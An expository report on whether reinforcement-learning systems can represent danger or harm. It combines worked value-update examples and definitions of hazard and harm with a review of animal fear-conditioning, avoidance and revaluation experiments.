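# Whether Systems Trained by Reinforcement Can Represent Danger or Harm

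## What it means to represent something as dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and a training rule adjusts the program so that it tends to collect more reward over time. To discourage an action, a designer attaches a penalty to it, which is a lower reward than the program would otherwise have received and usually a negative number. People and animals also learn from bad outcomes, but a person who burns her hand on a stove usually learns more than to avoid it. She also comes to believe that the stove can hurt her and could hurt her child. Can a program that learns from penalties form anything like that belief, or does it learn only that some actions lower its reward? Before experiments can answer this question, researchers need to define what would count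 as representing something as dangerous.

Take a program that controls a robot arm in a kitchen. For the action "touch the hotplate" it stores one number, Q, which predicts the reward that will follow. Each time the arm touches the plate and a reward r arrives, the program applies the rule

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The arrow means "replace the old Q with this". The step size, α (alpha), fixes how far Q moves towards what has just happened. With α = 0.5, a starting value of 0 and a penalty of −10 at every touch, three touches give:

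| Touch | Q before | r − Q | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −8.75 |

Each touch moves Q half the remaining distance to −10. If the −10 stood for a lost token in a game instead of a burn, every figure in the table would be the same, so Q does not contain whatever distinguishes the two. Q also does not preserve the number of bad events, since a single penalty of −17.5 would also have left it at exactly −8.75.

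That is true of Q, but the program may have other parts. The philosopher Julia Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning* that in deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns its own internal representations while the system pursues reward. A network that receives camera images might come to encode heat, skin, or injury. The arithmetic shows that the penalty does not distinguish a burn from a lost token, but the program could still be able to learn that difference from another source.

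### Values, policies and models

The quantity r − Q in the table is a prediction error, the difference between the reward the program received and what it had predicted. The program learns by using this error to update Q. Q is a value, meaning the total future reward that the program predicts from a situation or an action. In the kitchen example, the episode ends with the touch, so that total is a single penalty. Usually more rewards or penalties follow, so the value of an action can differ from its immediate reward. In an example from Haas, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

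Low values spread backwards in the same way. Suppose the arm rolls through a doorway, without a penalty, and then reaches for the plate. A method called temporal-difference learning moves the earlier prediction towards the later one. Similarly, a forecaster who predicted a 90% chance of Saturday rain on Monday, then 60% on Tuesday, would learn to lower the Monday forecast. With the same step size and no discount for delay, the doorway's value drops from 0 to −4.375, half of −8.75, even though nobody would call the doorway dangerous.

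A policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. If the policy is always to take the action with the highest value, the arm never touches the hotplate again after one penalty, because touching it has a value of −5 and leaving it alone has a value of 0. The last two rows of the table can occur only if the program sometimes tries an action at random. Without random actions, the program keeps the −5 indefinitely even if the owner switches the hotplate off after the first touch, because it never gets the experience that would correct the value.

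All of this is model-free learning, which stores only values or action tendencies. Model-based learning also stores which situations each action leads to. Suppose a maze has two successive left-or-right choices and ends in four boxes worth 0, 4, 2 and 3, from left to right. Both kinds of learner will learn to turn left and then right, for 4. The experimenter then places the learner directly in that box, where it now finds a reward of only 1. The model-free learner has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before its choice at the entrance changes. The model-based learner can immediately work out that the best route is now right and then right again, for 3, without having walked it since the change. But a model in this sense need only predict situations and rewards, so a program could plan perfectly to avoid a reward of −10 without holding any information about anyone getting hurt.

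A machine's designer decides what earns a reward. Animals have no such designer, which creates a puzzle that Haas describes and the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, so the animal itself has to determine its value. Evolved mechanisms may turn some sensations into pleasant or unpleasant signals. People may also set goals for themselves and treat progress towards them as rewarding. Haas leaves the question open. On any of these accounts, the signal is distinct from the damage, since a burn injures skin even if no signal follows, and a program can receive a reward of −10 when nothing has been harmed.

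### Hazard, harm and danger

Safety engineers have defined most of the terms needed here. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard.

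Danger is the possibility of harm to someone or something, whether or not the harm occurs. A glowing hotplate in an empty kitchen is a hazard. When a child walks in, the situation becomes hazardous, and the child is in danger even if they leave without touching anything. Danger is always to someone or something in particular. The hotplate, for example, endangers the child but not the kettle standing on it.

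Danger can be present when nothing bad happens, which is a problem for a learner whose only evidence is what did happen. Suppose the action in the example is now reaching across the plate. Three reaches end in contact and a reward of −10, and the next five happen to miss and give a reward of 0. The rule brings Q from −8.75 back to about −0.27, although the plate is as hot as ever. With a smaller step size, Q would change more slowly and could settle near the average reward for a reach, but it would still be only an average.

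The meaning of "possibility" is disputed. ISO/IEC define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, where the probability depends on exposure, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some philosophers instead tie danger to how easily the harm could happen. *Probability and Danger* (Williamson, 2009) argues that safety depends on what happens in close possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone, and not on probabilities. The paper is about knowledge, but the idea also applies to physical danger. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of the climber Honnold, who could easily fall to his death although his skill makes a fall unlikely.

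An expected reward is not enough to represent danger on either reading, so what follows does not depend on choosing between them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of −1,000 and a certain −1 both have an expected value of −1, so that number alone cannot distinguish them. Under the engineers' guide, people should weigh probability and severity as two components when they decide what risk is tolerable. On the closeness reading, too, a disaster that could easily happen differs from a scratch that certainly will.

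Harm is harder to define than danger. The most common account compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) says that an event is harmful overall for someone if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. Computer scientists have since turned versions of that comparison into formulas. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) discusses two other views, that harm is being worse off than before and that harm is being badly off. She defends the first of these as more plausible than the counterfactual account. A burned hand normally counts as harm on all three accounts, but they can disagree about a patient whose drug slows a fatal illness, since she is worse off than last year but better off than she would be without the drug.

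The common account also has a well-known difficulty with omissions. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but hardly anyone would say that Batman has harmed him. Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026) argues that these accounts fail in most standard cases, because it is usually neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm. "Worse off than one would otherwise have been" is therefore a contested working definition. A penalty is also comparative, since it is lower than the reward that would otherwise have come, but the comparison is between two scores rather than two conditions of a victim.

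### Representation and the possibility of error

An internal state represents something when the world has to be a certain way for the state to be accurate. The usual mark of representation is therefore the possibility of error. A person who takes a cold stove to be hot is mistaken. The kick when a doctor taps a knee may be weak or late, but it is neither true nor false, so it cannot be mistaken. What a state represents is called its content, and the content determines what would make the state accurate or mistaken.

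By that standard Q may well represent something. Its value is −8.75 and the penalty is −10, so the prediction is off by 1.25. But Q would be mistaken about the penalty, not about whether the plate can burn. Suppose an engineer permanently cools the hotplate but leaves the −10 in the software. Q is still a fair prediction, while a state with the content "this plate can burn" has become false. If the engineer instead deletes the penalty and leaves the plate hot, Q is badly wrong even though the plate can still burn. The two contents are different because they go wrong in different circumstances, even if in ordinary training they are right or wrong together.

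A smoke alarm that sounds over burnt toast is right if it represents smoke and wrong if it represents fire, and philosophers have rival theories of what determines which one it represents. The example separates the two possibilities because burnt toast produces smoke without a fire. An experimenter who wants to know whether a system's internal state represents danger or score likewise has to find or build situations in which danger and score don't go together.

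### Four claims about a system and a hazard

It is easy to move from "the robot avoids the stove" to "the robot knows that the stove is dangerous" to "the robot is afraid of it" without noticing that these are different claims. There are at least four such claims to distinguish.

In the weakest sense, a system represents something as dangerous if it reacts to the hazard. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* does this. It swims by rotating its flagella, and when it heads towards a higher concentration of a harmful chemical, it reverses the rotation more often, which makes it tumble and set off in a random new direction. It therefore tends to drift away from the chemical. It needs a brief memory to detect the change in concentration, but probably no lasting one.

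A stronger claim is that the system assigns the hazard a low value, as the kitchen program does with its −8.75. On some theories, that would already be a kind of aversion. Haas defends the view that to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it below the level of awareness, which extends naturally to dislike. She also discusses the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who holds that a creature is averse to something when it uses its capacity to represent that thing to make it count as a punishment. Schroeder's view presupposes that the creature can already represent the thing, since the punishment signal marks it as bad but doesn't supply the representation.

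The claim at issue in this report is that the system represents the hazard as able to cause harm. Someone who reads the warning label on a bottle of bleach represents bleach this way without ever having swallowed any. Such a representation does not guarantee avoidance, since many people who know that smoking is harmful still smoke.

The last claim is that the system feels fear. In people, representing danger and feeling fear can each occur without the other. An electrician who calmly isolates a live cable represents the danger but may feel little fear, while a person with a phobia of house spiders may be terrified of one they know is harmless. Evidence that a machine represents danger is therefore not evidence that it is afraid.

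### Five tests

This report uses the following five tests to assess whether a system represents harm. No research field uses them as a set, and there is no overall pass mark. Each test helps rule out a simpler explanation for behaviour that looks like an understanding of danger, and a system may pass one and fail the rest.

A state that represents danger must be distinguishable from the avoidance response and from the value estimate. One way to check is to add a reward that outweighs the penalty for taking the risk. For example, a robot arm might lose 10 points for touching a hotplate but gain 30 for reaching what is behind it. The net value is now 20, so the arm reaches out. If some internal state still marks the plate as it did before, that state is neither the response nor the value. If no such state remains, the system probably represented only the total value.

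*Specificity* requires the state to distinguish kinds of bad outcome, not only amounts. People do this routinely. Under the vocabulary of the IEC, one of the two standards bodies behind the safety guide, they can qualify "hazard" by the expected harm, as in "electric shock hazard", "crushing hazard" or "drowning hazard". To test a program, the experimenter would give a burn, a shock and a lost token the same reward of −10 and look for a difference. That difference must affect what the system does, for instance by leading it to choose an oven glove for a hotplate and an insulating glove for a bare wire. Different internal activity alone is not enough, because it could reflect only that the plate and the wire look different.

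A system passes the *revision* test if new information changes the state without new penalties. A cook who hears that the power is off can stop treating the plate as hot before touching it. The kitchen program, with its single Q, cannot do this. The model-based learner in the maze can, but it does so by updating its record of what was in a box, and that record may have held only a reward. Passing this test alone therefore doesn't show that a system represents danger. An apparent failure is also inconclusive, because an experimenter who watches only behaviour could miss a revision. The person with the spider phobia, for example, goes on flinching after accepting that the spider is harmless.

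*Transfer* means that the state covers hazards that the system was never penalised for. Some transfer can result from similar appearance alone. A neural network tends to give similar values to similar inputs, so a program penalised for touching hotplates may also avoid any glowing orange coil, including the harmless one in a decorative fireplace. Dry ice is a better test because it injures skin, as a hotplate does, but is extremely cold and looks nothing like one. A system that groups dry ice with the hotplate and excludes the fireplace is sorting by something closer to harm than to appearance.

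*Whose harm* is the most demanding requirement. The state must represent who would be worse off, and compared with what. A plate at 70°C might leave the robot's rubber fingertip intact but burn a child's hand, so the state should differ depending on who is reaching for it. The comparison matters when every option hurts. If someone yanks the child away from the plate and bruises her wrist, she is worse off than she was a second earlier but better off than she would have been if she had touched it. A system that only counts injuries will classify the rescue as harm. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right, so experimenters need to state which one they used.

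None of the five tests shows whether a system has feelings. A program could pass them all and feel nothing, and a frightened animal could fail the last one if it had no notion of what would have happened otherwise.

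## How animals and people learn to avoid what has hurt them

The rule that updates Q in the kitchen program has the same form as a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to describe how animals learn. Researchers still use that rule, along with later versions, to model how people and animals learn about aversive events, which an animal will work to escape or avoid, such as a shock or a burn. The question about the robot arm therefore also applies to a rat that learns to fear a tone that comes before a shock. Does the rat learn that a shock is coming, or does the tone only acquire a low value?

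### A fear-conditioning experiment

In fear conditioning, an experimenter presents a harmless signal, called the cue, shortly before an aversive event and measures how the subject's reaction to the cue changes. Tzovara, Korn and Bach (2018) ran three experiments of this kind with people in *Human Pavlovian fear conditioning conforms to probabilistic learning*. In the first, they set the shock strength separately for each volunteer. They raised the strength until the volunteer found it painful, then gave 14 weaker shocks of random strength and asked for ratings from 0 to 100. They then ran the experiment at the strength that matched a rating of 85, which was uncomfortable but not painful.

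Volunteers then watched a screen that turned blue or red for four seconds at a time, with black intervals of 7 to 11 seconds. Each colour appeared 80 times. One colour ended with a half-second shock to the forearm on half of its appearances, and the other never did. Volunteers knew that one colour might be more likely to bring a shock, but had to learn which one and how often the shocks came.

Nobody could prevent the shocks, so there were no choices from which to measure learning. The researchers instead measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly in anticipation. They analysed only the trials without a shock, so that sweating caused by the shock would not distort the results. A second experiment left a one-second gap between the colour and the shock. A third replaced the colours with two tones, so that the researchers could also measure pupil size without changes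 in brightness affecting it. In all three experiments, people reacted more strongly to the cue that sometimes preceded a shock.

The Rescorla-Wagner model describes this learning with the rule

x ← x + η(u − x)

Here x is how strongly the person expects a shock after a given cue, and u is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. η (eta) is the learning rate, like α in the kitchen program. The researchers started x at 0.5 for both cues. With η = 0.2, a shock on the first trial raises x to 0.6, and no shock lowers it to 0.4. After many trials, x is close to 0 for the safe colour and moves up and down around 0.5 for the other colour.

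Because η is fixed, a late shock changes x as much as an early one would from the same starting value. A probabilistic learner takes into account how much evidence it already has. The version that Tzovara and her co-authors tested estimates the chance of a shock as a/(a + b), where a is the number of shocks so far plus one and b is the number of shock-free trials plus one. The first shock raises this estimate from 0.5 to about 0.67. After 40 shocks and 40 shock-free trials, the estimate is 0.5 again, but one more shock raises it only to about 0.506. The learner also tracks its uncertainty, which falls as trials accumulate.

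Tzovara and colleagues compared seven models. They recruited 102 people, 23 of them only for a separate experiment to tune the skin conductance analysis. After exclusions, mostly for faulty recordings or a missing response to the shock, the comparison included 23, 18 and 19 people for skin conductance and 18 for pupil size. The probabilistic model best explained skin conductance in all three experiments. Skin conductance followed a mixture of the expected chance of a shock and the uncertainty about it, while pupil size followed only the expected chance.

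The probabilistic model had an advantage partly because it was simpler. It has no learning rate to adjust to each person, and the comparison method penalizes models for each adjustable parameter. It fit the data about as well as its rivals. It explained 21% of the variation in skin conductance in the first experiment and 18% in the third, but an older model did better in the second. For pupil size, it tied with Rescorla-Wagner at 17%.

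Other studies also count against a fixed learning rate. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) reviews several in which models with a changing rate described fear conditioning better than models with a fixed one. In these models, learning speeds up after large prediction errors and slows down after small ones. But like the kitchen program's Q, they do not distinguish one kind of outcome from another. The equations fit the volunteers' sweating but do not include the knowledge, which the volunteers surely had, that they were waiting for a shock.

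### The puzzle of avoidance

Outside the laboratory, an animal that expects something bad can often act to prevent or stop it. Psychologists distinguish escape, which ends an aversive event that has begun, from avoidance, which prevents one. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes an early avoidance experiment by the Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev. A person rested a palm and a finger on electrodes, a bell rang two seconds before each shock, and lifting the finger broke the circuit. At first people lifted the finger when they felt the shock, but within a few trials they began to lift it when they heard the bell.

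Escape is easy to explain because the response stops the pain. When an animal successfully avoids the pain, nothing happens after the response, so it is hard to see what reinforces it. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016) points out that the absence of an aversive event is ubiquitous. A rat grooming itself in its cage also receives no shock, but it does not learn to groom more as a result. The puzzle was especially awkward for the behaviourists who dominated psychology at the time. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) explains that behaviourist principles ruled out explaining behaviour by an event that had not occurred.

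In 1947 the psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed an explanation of avoidance learning that became known as two-factor theory. The animal first learns, by ordinary fear conditioning, to fear a signal that comes before a shock. When it then does something that turns off the signal or lets it escape the signal, its fear drops, and this relief reinforces the response. On Mowrer's view, the animal is escaping the signal, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

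Experiments with dogs soon challenged the theory that fear drives avoidance. In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon, Lyman Wynne and their colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a shock. According to the theory, hearing the signal repeatedly without a shock should reduce the dogs' fear and eventually stop the jumping. In an experiment that Krypotos and colleagues recount, the dogs kept jumping at a buzzer long after the experimenters had permanently turned off the shock.

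Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that come without any signal. In a typical experiment, a shock arrives every five seconds, and each response postpones the next shock by 30 seconds. Defenders of Mowrer's theory replied that the passage of time could itself become a warning signal. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since researchers can always propose some internal cue to explain the result.

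Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed a rival account in 1973. On their view, the dog expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. It prefers no shock, so it jumps. Each jump confirms that jumping leads to no shock, and the dog never stays long enough to find out that staying has become safe too. Similarly, the robot arm in the kitchen kept a value of −5 for a hotplate that the owner had switched off. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* groups Seligman and Johnston with other theorists who hold that animals choose responses by the long-term outcome they expect from each.

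Mowrer's theory requires only that the dog fear the signal and feel relief when it ends, whereas Seligman and Johnston's requires the dog to represent the shock it would receive if it stayed. Persistent jumping supports Seligman and Johnston's theory only if a learner without that representation would have stopped, but reinforcement learning can produce a learner that lacks it and keeps jumping.

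### The reinforcement learning solution

One common design, the actor-critic, divides the learner into two parts. The critic learns the value of each situation, and the actor learns how strongly to prefer each response. The same prediction error trains both. With no discount for delay, it is

prediction error = reward + value of the next situation − value of the current situation

Suppose a light comes on and is followed by a shock worth −10. With a step size of 0.5, one such shock takes the value of the light from 0 to −5. When the light next comes on, the dog happens to jump over the barrier in time and lands in a safe compartment with a value of 0. No reward arrives, so the prediction error is

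0 + 0 − (−5) = +5

The error is positive because the dog's situation is now better than predicted, even though nothing good has happened to it. This error strengthens the dog's preference for jumping. *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008) models avoidance as this kind of learning. Lloyd and Dayan show that the model closely matches Mowrer's theory, with the critic's negative values corresponding to conditioned fear and the positive error taking the place of relief.

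If the same step size of 0.5 applies to the actor, whose preference for jumping starts at 0, the first three jumps give:

| Jump | Value of the light before | Prediction error | Preference for jumping after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | +5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −2.5 | +2.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | −1.25 | +1.25 | 4.375 |

The value of the light rises back towards 0, so any fear that corresponds to it should fade. The preference for jumping persists because none of the errors is negative. A dog that learned this way would keep jumping calmly after the experimenters disconnected the shock, with no expectation of what would happen if it stayed.

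In practice, avoidance often fades eventually, and a small penalty for each jump can explain why. If the penalty is 0.1, the value of the light settles near −0.1. If the dog then happens to stay put and nothing happens, the error is +0.1, which strengthens staying. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* includes such a penalty in its model and compares the model with rodents that had received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then opened a way out and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the animals left faster and faster. They kept leaving for many more trials and stayed past the time when the shock used to come only after about 270. Preventing shocks cannot have reinforced leaving, because there were none to prevent, but a change in what the animals predicted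 could have.

Some evidence from the brain fits this account. Certain neurons release the chemical dopamine in a pattern that resembles the prediction error for rewards. In an experiment that Lloyd and Dayan describe, a cue for an unavoidable shock lowered dopamine in part of the brain. When the animals could avoid the shock, dopamine rose on trials where they succeeded and fell on trials where they failed. Drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor also impair avoidance learning but leave fear conditioning intact, as one would expect if separate parts of the brain acted as critic and actor. The drug result is harder to interpret because the same drugs can make animals freeze more after a shock, which prevents them from jumping.

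In *Temporal difference models describe higher-order learning in humans*, Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues used brain imaging while people learned that one cue predicted another, which in turn predicted pain. Temporal-difference learning, which updates earlier predictions using later ones, described how the participants learned these predictions.

### Where a single score falls short

The actor-critic receives one number, in which food counts as positive and a shock as negative. Mammals seem to process rewards and punishments at least partly in different brain areas. Tzovara and colleagues note that learning to link a cue with a shock depends on changes in the amygdala and on a circuit distinct from the one for learning about rewards. They also call the evidence for threat prediction errors in the brain contradictory, while the evidence for reward prediction errors is ample.

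Avoidance and reward partly overlap in the brain. The review *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* finds that a better-than-expected avoidance outcome raises dopamine in some of the same regions as a better-than-expected reward. According to *A Transient Dopamine Signal Represents Avoidance Value and Causally Influences the Demand*, however, the two outcomes produce different behaviour and dopamine responses, and avoiding something bad remains partly aversive in a way that receiving a reward is not.

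People's choices also suggest that they keep good and bad outcomes apart. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, Yamamori, Robinson and colleagues (2023) had about 370 people choose repeatedly online between two options. One gave a reward more often but sometimes also played a scream mixed with a high-pitched sound. The other gave a reward less often and never made the noise. The best-fitting model estimated the chances of reward and noise separately for each option, with a separate learning rate and weight for each kind of outcome. The result held in a second group of about 630 people. In this model, a large reward can outweigh the noise without changing the estimate of how likely the noise is, which is not possible with the kitchen program's Q. But that estimate would be the same for any unpleasant event that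 occurred equally often.

A second difference is that animals do not have to learn every defence. Trial and error would be a poor way to learn about predators, because the first mistake may be fatal. In 1970 the psychologist Robert Bolles argued that each species has its own built-in defensive reactions and learns an avoidance response quickly only when it resembles one of them. These reactions depend on how close the threat is in space and time. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (Raymond, Steele and Seriès, 2017) describes rats that investigated cautiously when they smelled a cat but ran for their burrows or froze when they met one. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) reports that rats froze straight after a cue for shock but jumped, bit and squealed just before and after the shock itself.

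An animal's built-in reactions can work against its interests. Lloyd and Dayan cite squirrel monkeys that responded to shocks by pulling at the leash on their collars. Each pull brought the next shock sooner, but the monkeys could not stop pulling. A learner that only did more of whatever raised its score would have stopped.

Yamamori and Robinson describe a simple model of the same conflict in people. The overall value of an active response is Q + πV, where Q is the learned value of the action, V is the value of the situation and π (pi) is the strength of the built-in reaction. Suppose pressing a button prevents a shock, so that Q is 0 for pressing and −5 for waiting, and V is −5. If π is 0.5, pressing has an overall value of −2.5, which is still better than waiting. If π is 1.5, the value of pressing falls to −7.5, so the person waits and is shocked. People show this bias towards inaction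 when the punishment is still to come, but when something unpleasant is already happening, the bias favours active escape.

Rigoli and colleagues built a model in which a built-in reaction, such as freezing, gains influence as a threat gets closer and as the animal's control over it shrinks. In one simulation, a rat learned to press a lever after a red signal, which always prevented a shock. After a black signal, even the best action prevented the shock only 20% of the time. As the value of the black signal fell, the rat became more likely to freeze, which led to more shocks and lowered the value further.

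Animals also learn to associate some cues with some harms much more readily than others. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water and set off a light and a noise as they drank. Some of the rats then became ill from radiation or a toxin, and others received a shock. The experimenters later presented the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided only the taste, while those that had been shocked avoided only the light and noise. If illness and shock had acted as a single penalty that lowered the value of every cue present, both groups would have avoided all the cues.

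Taste aversions can form after one bout of illness, even when the illness comes hours after the meal. Seligman called such associations "prepared", and suggested that evolution also explains why phobias of snakes and heights are much more common than phobias of electrical outlets. In experiments from the 1970s onwards, Arne Öhman and colleagues paired pictures with electric shocks and found that fear responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer after the shocks stopped than responses to flowers and mushrooms. Later studies have not replicated this consistently. Graham Davey argued that people may instead expect snakes to be followed by something bad because of what they already know or have heard.

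Garcia and Koelling's result is much firmer, and it bears directly on the specificity test, which asks whether a system distinguishes kinds of bad outcome. Their rats treated illness and shock differently, but an engineer could produce the same pattern with two penalty signals, one that adjusts the values of tastes and another that adjusts the values of sights and sounds. Neither signal would need to carry information about what was wrong with the body, so the result does not show that a rat represents illness as a kind of harm.

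### Felt fear and the content of learning

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who helped trace the circuits involved in fear conditioning, distinguishes the circuits that detect threats and control reactions such as freezing from the conscious feeling of fear, which he thinks depends on further processes in the brain. On this view, a rat's freezing shows that a defensive circuit is active but not what the rat feels, if it feels anything. LeDoux prefers the name "threat conditioning" because "fear conditioning" suggests that the experiments measure a feeling, which he argues they mostly do not. Tzovara and her colleagues also use "threat conditioning".

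Öhman and Joaquim Soares found some evidence in people for LeDoux's distinction between the feeling of fear and defensive reactions. Their volunteers still showed conditioned reactions to pictures that appeared too briefly for them to recognise consciously. A bodily reaction therefore does not require conscious recognition of the cue, though the volunteers may have felt vaguely uneasy. Other neuroscientists, including Michael Fanselow, reject the distinction and attribute both the feeling and the reactions to one fear system.

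Much of the modelling work does not address this dispute. Yamamori and Robinson, for example, treat a negative value as a model of fear, partly because skin conductance tracks it. If LeDoux is right, skin conductance is evidence only about the defensive circuit. But even if Fanselow is right and the rat feels afraid, it could fear the light without expecting anything in particular to follow it.

Reinforcement learning equations fit much of how people and animals learn about aversive events, including the persistent avoidance that earlier theories could not explain, once researchers add changing learning rates and built-in reactions. But this fit does not establish what the learner represents. Two dogs might learn to jump when a light signals a shock, one because it has only a low value for the light and a strong preference for jumping, and the other because it expects a shock if it stays.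 Both may keep jumping long after the shocks have ended. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change how bad the shock is while the light is off, then see whether either dog behaves differently the next time the light comes on.

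## Experiments that separate expecting a harm from learning a penalty

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind, known as revaluation tests, since the 1970s. The key measurement is the animal's reaction to the cue before the cue and the changed outcome have ever occurred together.

Suppose a light has always come before a mild shock with a value of −4. One animal has stored only a value of −4 for the light. Another has stored that the light leads to the shock and that the shock has a value of −4. The experimenter then gives both animals several stronger shocks, each with a value of −10, while the light is off. When the light next comes on, its value for the first animal is still −4, because the learning rule changes a cue's value only when the cue is present. The second animal can work out a value of −10 for the light, because it knows that the light leads to the shock and has learned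 the shock's new value.

The first animal would catch up with the second if the light began to precede the stronger shock. With a step size of 0.5, the light's value would fall to −7 after one pairing and to −8.5 after two. Only the light's first appearance therefore clearly distinguishes the two animals. Experimenters often leave out the shock during the test so that the animal cannot learn from later appearances how bad the outcome has become.

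### Changing the outcome while the cue is absent

Robert Rescorla, who had helped to devise the learning rule, ran a test of this kind with rats in 1974. The rats first learned that a cue came before a moderate shock. Some then received severe shocks without the cue. Rescorla measured fear by how much the rats reduced their lever pressing for food while the cue was on, and those that had received severe shocks reduced it more. If the rats had stored only a value for the cue, their response to it should not have changed, because the cue was absent during the severe shocks.

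A related result counts against the possibility that severe shocks simply made the rats more fearful of everything. Rescorla also trained rats with a second cue that came before the first cue but never before a shock. Severe shocks did not increase their fear of the second cue, though they should have if they made the rats more fearful in general. The rats' fear of that cue apparently did not depend on a memory of the shock. In that respect the second cue resembles the doorway in the kitchen example, which acquired a low value because it led to the hotplate.

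Making an outcome milder can also change behaviour. In an experiment Rescorla published in 1973, rats learned that a light came before a loud noise. He then repeated the noise without the light until the rats stopped startling at it. Afterwards, the light frightened them less than it frightened rats that had not become used to the noise. General jumpiness cannot explain this result, though the rats might have become calmer overall.

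The effect does not extend easily to shocks. Robinson and Trask (2026), in *Unconditional stimulus deflation is stimulus specific*, taught rats that a ten-second noise ended in a strong footshock. The next day, some rats received ten weak shocks without the noise, some spent the same time in the chamber without shocks, and the rest stayed in their home cages. A day later, all three groups froze about equally when they heard the noise. The result was the same whether the rats received the weak shocks in a new chamber or in the training chamber. Each experiment used only 24 rats, but a statistical comparison favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 23 to 1 in the first and 17 to 1 in the second.

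This failure does not show that the rats had stored only a value. A rat that remembered the strong shock could treat the weak one as a different event, just as someone scalded by boiling water does not conclude from a lukewarm bath that boiling water is mild. Robinson and Trask similarly suggest that the weak shock was too unlike the original to bring back the memory of it. Rescorla, by contrast, had used the same noise throughout. Robinson and Trask also point out that freezing may be a less sensitive measure than a rat's willingness to keep pressing for food.

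### The salt experiment

Another test changes the animal's body and keeps the outcome the same. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with a solution about three times as salty as seawater. Rats rarely drink anything so salty by choice, so a tube delivered it into their mouths. Before each dose, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. A different lever and sound came before a dose of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing.

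The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings of levers with solutions, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. None of the rats had ever been short of salt, so they had never had a chance to learn that it could taste good.

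The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third lever. When the researchers later delivered the salty solution again, the rats reacted to it as they would to a pleasant taste. After the rats had had free access to salt for several days, the lever attracted them much less, even though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

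The kitchen program could not have done this, because its rule would have given the salt lever a negative value and nothing had happened since to raise it. The rats must have stored something about the lever that distinguished salt from other unpleasant outcomes, so that a need for salt could change their response to that lever in particular.

Rats do not always show this flexibility. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats had learned actions that produced salt. When those rats became short of salt, they did not perform the actions until they had tasted salt again in their new state. A rat may therefore approach a cue for salt at once but fail to work for salt, because its learned actions still follow the old value.

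### Simpler explanations of the salt result

How much does a rat have to know to behave this way? The least demanding explanation is that bodily need adjusts a stored value at the moment when the rat meets the cue. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a model of this kind. Leaving out any later rewards, the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt is

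value now = r + log κ

Here r is the value the rat has already learned, and κ (kappa) reflects the rat's current state. When the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −4 keeps that value. If salt depletion raises log κ to 6, the value becomes +2, and the rat approaches the lever.

The equation reproduces the reversal but does not explain why only the salt lever changed. If log κ had risen to 6 for every cue, the value of the lever that predicted nothing would have risen from 0 to +6, so the rats would have approached it too. The need for salt must affect only the salt lever, which requires some link between that lever and salt. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats had a sensory memory of saltiness, which the brain converted into a new value when the lever appeared.

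*Reward Bases* describes a rival model that does not need a memory of the taste. The learner keeps a separate prediction for each type of reward and weights these predictions by its current needs. Suppose the salt lever predicts 4 units of salt and no sugar. When the body has enough salt, the weight on salt might be −1, which gives the lever a value of −4. When the body runs short, the weight might rise to 1.5, which gives a value of 6. The sugar lever's value does not change, because the weight on sugar stays the same. This learner uses ordinary prediction errors and does not have to work out which events lead to which others.

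Other models connect need and reward in similar ways. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* takes a standard reinforcement learner and adds a term for how far the body has moved from its normal balance. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* makes the usefulness of salt depend on the animal's physiological state.

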